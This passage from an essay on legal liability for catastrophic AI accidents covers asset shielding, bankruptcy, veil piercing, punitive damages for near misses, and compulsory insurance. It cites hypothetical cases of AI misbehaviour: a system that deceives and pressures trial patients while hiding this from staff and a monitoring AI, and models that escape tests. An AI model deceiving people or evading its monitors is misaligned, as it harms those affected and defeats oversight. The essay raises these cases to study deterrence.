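A company can also try to avoid liability by buying the risky work from someone else. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) compared growth in the number of small companies across American industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability for slow-acting hazards was expanding. They found faster growth in industries where workers were more exposed to carcinogens, which they used as a measure of hazard. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small companies in the economy by about 20%.

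Because the comparison is between industries, other features of hazardous industries could explain part of the result. Diseases that appear decades later also give a company time to restructure, which a sudden AI accident would not. But a developer that expects such an accident can restructure in advance. Some oil shippers and cargo owners, for example, began looking for ways to limit their exposure as soon as it became clear that the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 would increase it.

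AI companies may put assets out of accident victims' reach for ordinary financial reasons. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36bn of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment had no confirmation that the deal had closed. If a developer that leases its chips goes bankrupt, victims cannot have the chips sold to pay their claims, because the leasing company owns them.

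### Who gets paid first

In an American bankruptcy, a lender with security over particular assets is paid from those assets before accident victims get anything. After the costs of the bankruptcy are paid, victims share what remains with other unsecured creditors, such as suppliers.

Suppose the $40bn developer has borrowed $10bn against its assets and would owe suppliers $100bn if it broke its long-term computing contracts. After the illustrative accident, the lender takes $10bn, which leaves $30bn for $300bn of claims. Victims receive ten cents on the dollar, or $20bn in total. The loan also weakens deterrence, because the shareholders now have at most $30bn of their own to lose. The precaution therefore saves them no more than $150m a year.

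Congress could put accident victims ahead of secured lenders. Lenders would then have a reason to insist on precautions, but they might instead charge more interest, which would leave shareholders with even less to lose.

A cloud company can be a supplier, lender and shareholder at once. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an Amazon filing that records $8bn of Anthropic notes, which were converting into non-voting shares, and a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. If Anthropic could not pay all its debts after a catastrophe, Amazon's shares would rank behind the victims' claims. Unpaid computing bills would normally rank equally with those claims, and any secured loan would rank ahead of them. Under limited liability, owning shares would not by itself make Amazon liable to the victims.

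### Bankruptcy as a way to settle mass claims

A company can also use bankruptcy to deal with thousands of lawsuits at once, even if it has plenty of money. In 2021, Johnson & Johnson faced about 38,000 claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer. It split its consumer business in two, put the talc claims into a new company called LTL Management, and had LTL file for bankruptcy two days later. The filing paused the lawsuits while the rest of the business carried on outside bankruptcy.

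Johnson & Johnson had promised to fund LTL, partly so that claimants could not attack the split as a transfer meant to cheat them. A federal appeals court dismissed LTL's bankruptcy case in 2023 because LTL could draw on roughly $60bn under that promise and was therefore not in financial distress. Two further attempts failed. A developer that copied the plan with less funding might be able to show distress, but claimants would have a better argument that it had moved assets to avoid paying them, and courts can reverse such transfers.

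Members of the Sackler family, who owned the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, offered up to $6bn towards its bankruptcy in return for immunity from lawsuits over opioids. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that bankruptcy law does not let a court impose that immunity on claimants who haven't agreed to it. A technology company therefore could not use a subsidiary's bankruptcy to end claims against itself without the claimants' consent, though they would still need a legal ground for suing it.

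### When a parent company has to pay

One ground for holding owners liable is veil piercing. The tests vary by state, but most courts ask whether the owner and the company operated as one, and whether treating them as separate would lead to fraud or injustice. Evidence that they operated as one includes mixing their money, ignoring separate records or leaving the company with far too little capital. An unpaid judgment alone is not usually enough injustice, because courts would then have to pierce the veil of every insolvent company.

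Delaware courts are particularly reluctant to hold shareholders liable for a company's debts, and generally look for misuse of the corporate form itself before doing so. Courts in other states often apply the law of the state where the company is incorporated, so Delaware's standard may also apply when shareholders of a Delaware company, such as Anthropic, are sued elsewhere.

Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, examined about 1,600 American cases. Courts pierced the veil in about 40% of them, but in only about 31% of the tort cases. No court in these cases held the shareholders of a publicly traded company liable. People usually sue only when they think they might win, so these figures do not show how often victims in general could pierce the veil.

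A parent can also be liable for its own actions. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the federal government wanted the parent of a chemical company to help pay for cleaning up a polluted plant in Michigan. The Supreme Court held that the parent would have to pay if the government could either pierce the veil or show that the parent itself had operated the plant, by managing or directing work specifically related to pollution.

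The Court distinguished running the plant from supervising the subsidiary. A parent may monitor performance, approve budgets and set general policies without becoming liable. It may also share directors and officers with the subsidiary, because courts presume that those people act for the subsidiary when they do its work. But one environmental manager in this case worked only for the parent and had played a large part in the plant's handling of pollution, so the Court sent the case back for a closer look at his role.

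*Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution statute, so it does not directly govern AI accidents, but the principle that a parent company is liable for its own wrongdoing is more general. If a parent's safety staff approved the release of a subsidiary's model despite alarming test results, victims could argue that the parent itself was negligent. That argument would probably not be available if the parent only provided money and reviewed the accounts.

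A parent company's group-wide safety team might prevent an accident, but its decisions could also make the parent liable for one. This gives the parent an incentive to leave safety to a subsidiary that could never pay for a catastrophe, which might reduce the parent's legal risk but not the risk of an accident.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied how the 1998 *Bestfoods* ruling affected pollution. The ruling gave parent companies new protection in regions where federal courts had held them liable for clean-up costs on broader grounds, and changed little elsewhere. After the ruling, toxic emissions from subsidiaries' plants rose by 5% to 9% more in the regions where parents gained protection than in the others. The increase seems to have come from lower investment in pollution control rather than higher production.

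This is better evidence than a comparison between industries, because the ruling changed the law for some plants and not others. It supports Shavell's prediction that less exposure to liability leads to less care. But the effect was moderate, and factory emissions differ from rare AI disasters. The plants also faced environmental regulation throughout, which probably limited how much they could cut back on care, whereas AI developers face much less regulation.

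### What Alphabet and Anthropic could pay

Google develops AI models and also runs the search and cloud businesses that provide most of the revenue of its parent, Alphabet, one of the world's richest corporate groups. Victims who won a case against Google might therefore be able to collect without piercing the corporate veil. That would change if Alphabet moved its frontier research to a subsidiary with few assets.

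Anthropic has no such parent. Large technology companies hold its shares but do not control it. According to its prospectus, the holders of its non-voting shares are mainly strategic business partners.

| 2026 figures | Alphabet | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | $40.6bn in the third quarter | $1.6bn in the first half, adjusted |
| Cash flow after capital spending | −$9.1bn in the third quarter | +$3.45bn in the first half |
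| Money raised from investors | $41.1bn in the third quarter | $81.3bn from its November listing |
| Future commitments | $1.08tn | $900.9bn |

Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) is the source for Alphabet's profit figure. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the group's capital spending came to 121% of the cash from its operations. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figure for its commitments, some of which run beyond 2031. A $200bn judgment would equal about five quarters of Alphabet's operating profit. That would hurt the group badly, but it could probably borrow or sell shares to pay the judgment over time.

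Anthropic has less profit but a lot of cash. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $122bn in cash and short-term investments before the listing, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the figure at $131bn. The listing raised another $81.3bn, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). If most of the proceeds reached the company, Anthropic could just about pay $200bn in cash.

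The company would then have little left for its suppliers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7bn of Anthropic's compute commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Only $213.8bn of an earlier total of $895.4bn was conditional or open to termination, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. Many might do so after a catastrophe, when the company needed their money.

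Friedman (2025) argued in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that no AI company was likely to be able to pay for a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125bn, or the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16tn. The richest companies now look able to pay for a disaster the size of Katrina, but the claim still holds for the pandemic. The $40bn company in the illustrative example is now more like a smaller developer, or a subsidiary of a large one, than like Alphabet or Anthropic.

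### Whether losing the company is deterrent enough

Anthropic's shareholders have far more to lose than the company's cash. *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (AP, 2026) reports that the offer price valued the company at $1.5tn. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first trades briefly valued it at more than $2tn. Shareholders might reasonably say that the risk of losing this value is reason enough to avoid a catastrophe.

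They would be right about the illustrative precaution. If the accident would destroy a company worth $1.5tn, halving its 1% yearly chance saves shareholders an expected $7.5bn a year, 25 times the precaution's cost. Even if the company survived and paid only the $200bn, the precaution would save an expected $1bn a year. Some of this deterrence does not depend on courts, because if a company's model caused a disaster, customers could leave before anyone proved negligence.

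The argument fails when the harm is much larger than the company. Suppose the accident would do $16tn of harm, and a precaution costing $10bn a year would halve the same 1% chance. Society's expected loss falls by $80bn a year, but the shareholders' falls by only $7.5bn, so they would rather not pay $10bn for the precaution.

The threat of business failure can also encourage haste. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Suppose skipping three months of tests raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point but lowers the chance that a rival ruins the business by two. Shareholders who would lose everything in either event would prefer to skip the tests. But people outside the company would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe and hardly any from a change in market leader.

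A high share price can also fall. If revenue disappointed and Anthropic's value fell to $40bn, its shareholders would have only $40bn to lose. They might then favour a risky release that could rescue the company, since creditors and victims would bear most of the loss if the release went wrong.

A disaster can also cost shareholders money that never reaches the victims. Much of a $1.5tn valuation is a forecast of future profits, and if investors abandon that forecast, the shares fall in value without generating any money for compensation.

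### Making shareholders pay the rest

Legislatures could close some of the gap by requiring developers to have insurance or, as Friedman proposes, by making rival developers cover what a bankrupt one cannot. They could also require a minimum level of assets. Shavell objects that a minimum would keep out companies that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. The owner of a chemical plant, for example, might be able to pay for $100,000 of expected harm but not the $2m that a serious accident could cost. A $200bn minimum for AI would exclude all but a few of the richest companies, however safe the others were.

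*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) proposed a more radical change. When a company cannot pay its tort victims, each shareholder would owe part of the shortfall in proportion to their holding. If the $40bn developer owed $200bn, a shareholder with 1% would pay $1.6bn of the $160bn shortfall.

Their main argument is that tort victims differ from other creditors. A bank that lends to a company knows it cannot pursue the shareholders, so it can charge more interest or ask for a guarantee. A pedestrian or hospital patient injured by the company never had a chance to bargain, so limited liability in effect forces them to subsidize the shareholders.

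Proportional liability also keeps shares easy to trade. If every shareholder were liable for the entire shortfall, a rich investor would have to worry that the others couldn't pay, and a share would be worth less to her than to a poor investor. Under the proposal, each share carries the same liability. Investors would presumably pay less for shares in careless companies, so managers would see a lower share price before any accident happened.

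Collecting the money would be difficult because a developer may have millions of shareholders and, as Alexander objected in 1992, courts in the victims' state may have no power over those who live elsewhere. But deterrence does not require every shareholder to pay. The illustrative precaution becomes worthwhile once shareholders expect to lose more than $60bn in total. Losing the company would cost them $40bn, so victims would need to collect just over $20bn more, about an eighth of the shortfall, and could seek it from the largest shareholders alone.

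Shareholders might also sell as soon as they heard of trouble. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore attach the liability to whoever held the shares when victims filed their claims or when managers first learned that claims were very likely, whichever came first. Anyone who bought shares after that date would not be liable. The date would be fairly clear for a sudden accident, but less clear if a developer had seen signs of the danger in its own tests for months.

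Joseph Grundfest argued in 1992 that if shareholders were liable, shares would tend to move to investors whom courts could not force to pay, such as foreign funds and companies with no other assets. These investors could ignore the liability and outbid everyone else, so the share price would no longer reflect the risk. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments as a way to reach foreign AI developers, and such treaties would help with foreign shareholders too. A statute could also require anyone with a large stake to hold it through a domestic bank that guaranteed payment.

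California's history is some evidence that share trading would survive. The state made shareholders liable for their proportion of a company's debts until 1931, and Mark Weinstein (2003) found no clear change in share prices when it introduced limited liability. But those companies could not have caused a $16tn disaster. Anthropic has about 18 billion shares, judging by its offer price and valuation. If the company paid $200bn of a $16tn judgment and its shareholders owed the rest, someone who had invested $8,300 would owe about $87,000. Few pension funds would want to own shares on those terms.

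Anthropic's share structure would also make it hard to divide liability among shareholders for damages the company cannot pay. A company owned by Anthropic's founders holds one share that carries 50.1% of the ordinary votes but no right to profits, while business partners hold non-voting shares that carry a right to profits. If liability followed the financial stake, the business partners would pay despite having no votes, and the founders' company would owe nothing on its controlling share. If liability followed votes, the founders' company would owe about half the shortfall but might have no money to pay it.

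The proposal fits subsidiaries much better. A wholly owned subsidiary has one shareholder, which is easy to find and often rich. Making the parent pay would remove the advantage of moving dangerous research into a company with few assets. It would also remove the incentive under *Bestfoods* for a parent to avoid supervising safety, because the parent would owe the same amount either way. A legislature could introduce this rule for frontier developers without changing anything for people who buy shares on a stock exchange.

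### Taking limited liability away from particular companies

A proposal that circulated online in 2026 would go further by letting a legislature designate a developer an "unlimited liability corporation" because of its past conduct. Victims could then pursue the personal assets of its chief executive and other decision-makers, and perhaps those of employees and shareholders. The proposal's author does not want such a law now, and mainly hopes that executives will worry about one.

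Personal liability could change an executive's decision. An executive who owns 2% of the $40bn developer and has another $2bn elsewhere would bear $6m a year of the precaution's cost. Under limited liability, the precaution would reduce her expected loss by $4m a year, so she would rather the company didn't take it. If she could also lose the other $2bn, it would reduce her expected loss by $14m a year, and she would want the company to take it.

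But the US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial, and a law that singled out one developer for its past conduct would probably count as one. A general law that covered every frontier developer and was passed in advance would have a better chance in court. It would also warn executives more clearly than the possibility of an angry legislature acting after a disaster. They might respond by moving their wealth into trusts or leaving the job to someone with less to lose.

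## Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes punitive damages for near misses, which are accidents that did limited harm but could easily have been catastrophes. Making shareholders or executives liable would let victims collect more money after a catastrophe, whereas Weil's proposal would make the developer pay earlier, after an accident it can afford.

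### Paying for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from the staff and another AI system that monitors it. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10m in total. The people who deployed the system presumably thought it was safe, so they could not have been confident that it would fail in such a limited way. If the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn, the expected harm was $2bn. Weil would divide that sum among the patients, giving each $20m in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

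Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for a plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, as it stood when the developer trained or deployed the model.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensation the developer could expect to pay.
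- EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injury also halve that risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the harms for which the developer could pay.

The last fraction directs punitive damages towards accidents that resemble the catastrophe. A passenger who is misquoted an air fare by a chatbot suffers a real loss, but would get little or nothing in punitive damages, because correcting that error does little to stop a model from escaping a test.

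Suppose that the strictly liable $40bn developer in the illustrative example also has a 10% chance each year of a near miss, in which its model escapes from a test and does $100m of damage to a power company. The $300m precaution halves this chance, as well as the 1% chance of the $200bn accident. That accident would leave $160bn unpaid, an expected $1.6bn a year. Since a near miss happens on average one year in ten, a court has to add $16bn to the damages for each one to recover this amount. The formula gives the same answer, with N at $1.6bn, CP at $100m, CT at $10m and the last fraction at 1.

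The precaution now saves the company $800m a year in expected punitive damages, $5m in compensation for near misses and $200m in its own losses from the catastrophe. The total is about $1bn, the same as for a company that could pay all damages in full.

The award also influences companies that could not pay it in full. A strictly liable company must have about $60bn to lose before the precaution is worthwhile, but punitive damages lower that threshold to about $5.5bn, because the company could then lose everything in a near miss, which is ten times as likely as the catastrophe.

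Weil is inconsistent about CT. He defines it as expected compensation, but suggests that courts could in practice use the compensation actually owed for harm the system has caused, since the developer will presumably have withdrawn the system. The clinical trial example works this way, because the patients' punitive damages add up to exactly $2bn. But the developer pays that amount only if the trial goes wrong. If the chance of that was 10%, it expected to pay $200m for a $2bn risk. For the illustrative developer, this method produces an award of $1.6bn instead of $16bn, or $800m if it has taken the precaution. The precaution then saves $325m a year, barely more than it costs.

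### Malice, ratios and harm to strangers

Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove against an AI developer. It would be easier to prove if a developer ignored one near miss and then had another. Weil would drop the malice or recklessness requirement, because compensation can be too low to deter a company whether or not anyone acted maliciously. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument in 1998 about wrongdoers who often avoid being sued. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil acknowledges that courts did not adopt their argument and probably won't adopt his. Many lawyers think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, which is hard to reconcile with imposing them on a careful company. State legislatures could change the rule, but Weil concedes that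 they almost never make suing easier.

The Constitution is a further obstacle. In *BMW of North America v. Gore*, a distributor had sold a repainted car as new. The buyer lost $4,000, and Alabama's courts awarded him $2m in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court (1996) found this grossly excessive, because a defendant must have fair notice of how severe a penalty could be. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the plaintiff's actual or potential harm, and what civil penalties exist for similar conduct.

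*State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003) made the second test stricter. An insurer had refused to settle claests against a driver, exposing him to a judgment far above his policy limit. The Court struck down punitive damages of $145m on top of $1m in compensation. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and that when compensation is substantial, punitive damages may be limited to the same amount. The illustrative award is 160 times the compensation.

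| Punitive damages per near miss (illustrative figures) | Multiple of compensation | Yearly saving from the $300m precaution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $205m |
| $100m | 1 | $210m |
| $900m | 9 | $250m |
| $1.9bn | 19 | $300m |
| $16bn | 160 | $1bn |

The company would not take the precaution even if punitive damages were nine times the compensation. It would break even at 19 times, so courts could change this decision without allowing the full 160 times.

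Weil's best precedent is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). An oil and gas company had used a worthless deed to try to reduce the royalties it owed. The victim lost only $19,000, in legal costs, but the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of $10m, 526 times as much. The lead opinion compared the award with the millions the victim could have lost if the scheme had worked. It also quoted a state court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. That example closely resembles a near miss, and $16bn is only 8% of the $200bn that the illustrative accident could have cost. But the gunman is reckless, and Justice Kennedy voted to uphold the award because the company had acted with malice.

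The Court has since narrowed the potential harm that counts. *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) concerned a smoker's widow who had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5m in punitive damages. The justices held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and that only potential harm to the plaintiff is relevant. Jurors may consider a grave risk to the public only when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. In the illustrative near miss, the plaintiff is one power company, and nearly all of the $160bn in harm would have fallen on other people.

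Weil could answer that other smokers had real injuries and could bring their own suits, whereas nobody can sue over a catastrophe that never happened. But the Court also worried that juries would have to guess how many strangers a defendant had hurt and how badly. They would have to guess even more about hypothetical victims. *State Farm* doesn't help Weil either, because the justices gave no weight to the Utah court's argument that the insurer would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases.

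Weil thinks a statute might satisfy the fair notice requirement by warning developers in advance. A federal statute would also avoid the objection in *Gore* that no state may use punitive damages to set policy for the whole country. Even a federal statute might not overcome the rule against using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who aren't parties to the case. Congress could instead impose a civil fine for near misses, though the Constitution forbids excessive fines.

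### Whether the developer can insure against the award

States disagree about whether companies may insure against punitive damages. California and New York forbid it, reasoning that wrongdoers should bear the punishment themselves. Delaware's supreme court allowed it in *Whalen v. On-Deck* (1986). Florida and Illinois generally forbid insurance for punitive damages arising from a company's own misconduct but allow it when the company is liable only because of what an employee did. Some large companies buy coverage in Bermuda to avoid these bans. A developer incorporated in Delaware with offices in San Francisco may not know which rule applies until a court decides.

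Whether developers can insure against punitive damages could determine whether the award deters anyone. Suppose an insurer covers the illustrative developer's punitive damages for a flat $1.6bn a year. Because the precaution doesn't lower the premium, it saves the company only about $200m, and the company declines it. If the insurer can check for the precaution and lower the premium by $800m, the company still has an incentive to take it. If the state forbids the cover, the company bears the risk of paying the $16bn itself and takes the precaution.

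A ban therefore works best when the developer is rich and the insurer can't see what the developer does. It works less well for a developer with only $4bn, because that is the most the developer can lose in a near miss. The precaution saves this developer $220m a year, so it would not spend $300m on it. An insurer that priced the risk accurately could give the developer a stronger incentive, if the developer could afford the premium.

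Bans on insuring punitive damages also conflict with the rest of Weil's plan. He combines punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance, as in a February talk listed by Harvard College (2026). He expects insurers to be more cautious than developers, but an insurer in a state with a ban would owe only the $100m of compensation after a near miss, so it would have little reason to investigate the risk of catastrophe. A statute that adopted his proposal would probably need to lift the ban. The usual argument for the ban, that people should not be able to insure themselves against punishment, is weak when an award requires no wrongdoing.

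Insurers may not offer enough cover anyway. Weil told AXRP that policies tended to stop at about $10bn, which is less than a single award in the illustration. He would let developers reduce the award by showing that they had more insurance for the catastrophe itself. If the illustrative developer had a $100bn policy, $60bn of the harm would go unpaid, and the award for a near miss would fall to $6bn.

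### Estimating the risk in court

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) expects courts' estimates of these risks to be erratic and to miss much of the available information. Trout prefers a state scheme that charges developers in advance. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk requires some estimate of how large that risk is, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed.

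Weil suggests that experts list the ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe and test each one. For each, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. If both are 10%, the combined chance is 1%. Multiplying each combined chance by the harm and adding up the results gives a minimum for N, because the list will be incomplete. The jury has to judge the risk by what the developer knew or should have known at the time. A near miss may help to show what the developer should have known, but the jury must not assume that the developer saw the accident coming. A worrying test result could add billions to an award, which would give developers another reason not to run such tests, unless courts could work out what a missing test would have found.

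Weil accepts that juries will make mistakes, but argues that punitive damages still deter if awards are right on average. This is true only if the company can pay each award. Suppose that nine juries in ten award no punitive damages and the tenth awards $160bn. The average is $16bn, but the illustrative developer can lose only $40bn, so the precaution saves it about $400m a year instead of $1bn. That saving still exceeds the precaution's cost, but a more expensive precaution might not be worthwhile.

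Trout also worries that developers would rather spend money on lawyers than on safety. Good lawyers would certainly be worth hiring, but even if they halved every illustrative award to $8bn, the precaution would still save the company about $600m a year, so it would have reason to pay for both.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more predictable rule, in which a fixed formula increases punitive damages for each item met on a checklist of dangerous features. Weil objects that many of the features are matters of degree and that nothing justifies weighting them equally. Weil would accept a statutory formula if someone found one that tracked the risk well.

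Deciding what counts as harm is also difficult. In almost every state, damages for a death leave out the value of the person's life to that person. If courts applied this rule literally, a quick and painless human extinction would lead to no damages, because there would be no medical bills and no bereaved relatives. Weil doubts that a court would do this, but suggests that legislatures add something like the $10m per life that federal regulators use. Purely financial losses raise a similar problem. If N excludes them, the unpaid part of the illustrative accident falls to $60bn, the award to $6bn and the precaution's yearly saving to about $500m.

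### Hidden accidents and disasters without warning

A developer might prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely, such as by blocking only the clumsy break-ins that people notice. If every near miss cost a fixed $16bn in punitive damages, halving their number would save the illustrative developer $805m a year, even though the chance of catastrophe would still be 1%. Weil's formula is meant to prevent this. When CT halves and N stays the same, the award doubles to $32bn, so the developer saves only the $5m in compensation.

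This protection fails once the award exceeds the company's assets. If the developer cut the annual chance of a near miss to 2%, the formula would set each award at $80bn, but the company could lose only $40bn. Its expected loss from near misses would fall by about $800m a year, again without reducing the risk of catastrophe. If it eliminated near misses, it would pay no punitive damages.

Developers could also settle quietly. A power company that has lost $100m might take $1bn rather than gamble on a jury awarding $16bn. Weil suggests sending part of each award to an AI safety fund, which would reduce the windfall to plaintiffs. But plaintiffs would then be more willing to settle, unless the fund also received a share of settlements.

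Some disasters may come without a near miss. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do serious harm without anyone catching it. Weil expects that many dangerous systems would reveal themselves earlier, because they have narrow goals or try something beyond their abilities. He adds that, for his proposal to work, a developer only needs to expect a good chance of a near miss before the catastrophe. The illustrative example partly supports him. With $40bn at stake, the precaution is worthwhile even if near misses happen in just one year in 200, half as often as the catastrophe. If they never happen, the saving falls back to $200m, and Weil concedes that his proposal would not work for risks without near misses.

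A near miss can't lead to punitive damages if nobody has a claim. If engineers catch an escaped model before it damages anything, no one can sue, however close it came to causing a catastrophe. Even the break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify, because courts generally require some compensation before they add punitive damages, and they may refuse to compensate the company for losses they regard as purely financial.

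## Compulsory insurance and what it does to care

Compulsory insurance is a legal duty to hold a set amount of liability cover as a condition of carrying on an activity. Much of its appeal is that a company pays premiums every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong, while it still has money. Punitive damages for a near miss come too late if the first accident is the catastrophe. American law already requires drivers and companies that transport hazardous waste, among others, to hold such cover.

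### Insurance, capital and bonds

A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe has little reason to buy liability insurance unless the law requires it. At a fair premium, equal to the insurer's expected payout, cover for the whole illustrative loss of $200bn costs $2bn a year. The $40bn developer would lose only $40bn in the accident, so four-fifths of its premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell showed in 1986 that a company in this position buys no cover if it cares only about its average return.

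The law could instead allow only companies with a minimum level of capital to develop frontier models. That capital is not reserved for victims, and lenders and suppliers can claim it too. Or the law could require a bond, which means the company either deposits money or pays a surety, usually an insurer, to promise payment if the company fails to meet its obligations. A bond creates less moral hazard than insurance because a surety that has to pay can try to recover the money from the company, whereas a liability insurer absorbs the loss.

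Liability cover also gives victims more than the same amount of capital would, because the insurer normally pays them and not other creditors. In the earlier bankruptcy example, victims received only $20bn of the developer's $40bn. With $100bn of cover, they would receive $100bn from the insurer and about $15bn from the bankruptcy.

### What the insurer can see

Besides compensating victims, compulsory insurance can restore the incentive to take care that a developer lacks when it could not afford to pay for the harm it might cause. An insurer that must cover the harm has reason to charge more for a riskier model. If precautions lower the premium, the developer gains from preventing even harm it could never have paid for itself.

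Suppose the law requires the $40bn developer, which is strictly liable, to hold $100bn of cover. A fair premium is $1bn a year without the $300m precaution and $500m with it, so the precaution saves $500m a year in premiums. An accident would still cost the company its $40bn, because $100bn of harm would remain after the insurer had paid. By making an accident less likely, the precaution reduces that expected loss by another $200m a year. The company takes the precaution because the total saving of $700m a year exceeds its cost.

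If the insurer cannot tell whether the company took the precaution, it charges $1bn either way. Taking the precaution then saves the company only the $200m it would have saved without insurance, so the company doesn't take it. With $200bn of cover from an insurer that can't observe precautions, the company would save nothing by taking it. More generally, in Shavell's 1986 model, full compulsory cover leads to the right amount of care if insurers can observe care, and to none if they can't.

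| Compulsory cover (illustrative figures) | Yearly saving from the $300m precaution if the insurer sees it | If the insurer does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200m | $200m |
| $20bn | $300m | $200m |
| $100bn | $700m | $200m |
| $180bn | $1bn | $100m |
| $200bn | $1bn | $0 |

If the insurer can see whether the company takes the precaution, any cover above $20bn is enough to change the company's decision. If it can't, insurance doesn't reduce care until cover passes $160bn, because up to that point an accident still takes everything the company has. Above $160bn, the policy starts to protect the company's own assets, and the company may take less care than it would without insurance. For example, if the same precaution cost only $150m, an uninsured company would take it to save $200m, but a company fully insured by an insurer that couldn't see the precaution would refuse it.

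Insurers can observe some precautions much more easily than others. The insurer of Shavell's nuclear power company, for instance, may be unable to tell how well the company trains its operators. An AI developer's insurer could probably check that a test environment has no connection to the internet, but would find it harder to judge whether the staff who monitor the model investigate odd behaviour.

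The wording of the mandate affects how much incentive a developer keeps to take precautions its insurer cannot observe. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reports that most of the statutes he examined let a company count its own assets towards the required sum. If that sum were $200bn, the $40bn developer would need only about $162bn of cover. After paying the premium, it would have about $38bn left, all of which it would lose in the accident, so an unobserved precaution would save it $192m a year. That is slightly less than the $200m it would save without insurance, whereas the precaution would save it nothing if every developer had to buy a $200bn policy. A legislature that doubts whether insurers can observe precautions at AI companies should therefore let developers count their own assets, or require a large deductible.

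Insurance can also improve the decision whether to release a model, even if the insurer knows only the average risk. In the earlier example, the uninsured $40bn developer would release the model worth $500m a year. If it had to carry $100bn of cover, it would hold the model back, because the premium and its own expected losses would total $1.4bn a year.

### When a capital requirement works better

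A capital requirement of a little over $60bn would also ensure that developers took the precaution, but it would shut out the $40bn developer unless it raised more money. An insurance requirement would let that developer continue if it paid the premium. Shavell finds that if insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best capital requirement.

If insurers cannot observe how much care is taken, either a capital requirement or an insurance requirement may be better. In one example, an accident does harm of 100, and spending 2.49 on care cuts its probability from 15% to 10%. People with assets of 50 take care because it reduces their expected loss by 2.50, slightly more than it costs. People with assets of 20 don't, because it would reduce theirs by only 1. A capital requirement of 50 excludes the careless group without affecting the careful one. An insurance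 requirement high enough to deter the careless group also forces the careful group to buy cover. After paying the premium, the careful group has only about 46 left to lose, so care reduces their expected loss by only 2.32 and they stop taking it.

Shavell chose these numbers so that a small premium would change the decision. The same effect is small for the illustrative developer, whose saving falls from $200m to $195m with a $1bn premium. It could matter more for a company with few assets and a large premium.

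Shavell's model treats injurers as individuals, some of whom can't afford insurance even though their activity is worthwhile. A company that can borrow against its future profits doesn't have this problem, so he thinks companies that endanger strangers should have to insure fully, provided insurers can observe how much care they take. He is more sceptical of a mandate when the victims are the company's own customers, because they may refuse to buy from a dangerous firm or pay less for its products. The case for compulsory insurance is therefore stronger for an AI model that might bring down a power grid than for one that gives its paying users bad advice.

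The model also covers only care that makes an accident less likely. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, adapt it to care that makes the accident smaller, and find that it may be best to ban everyone who could not pay in full. Their result fits the emergency shutdown system described earlier, which would halve the harm from the illustrative accident but save the uninsured $40bn developer nothing. Insurance is a less drastic remedy than a ban. With $100bn of cover, the insurer would pay for all of the smaller accident and the company would survive it, so the system would save the developer $400m a year even if the insurer did not know about the system.

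### Insurers as private regulators

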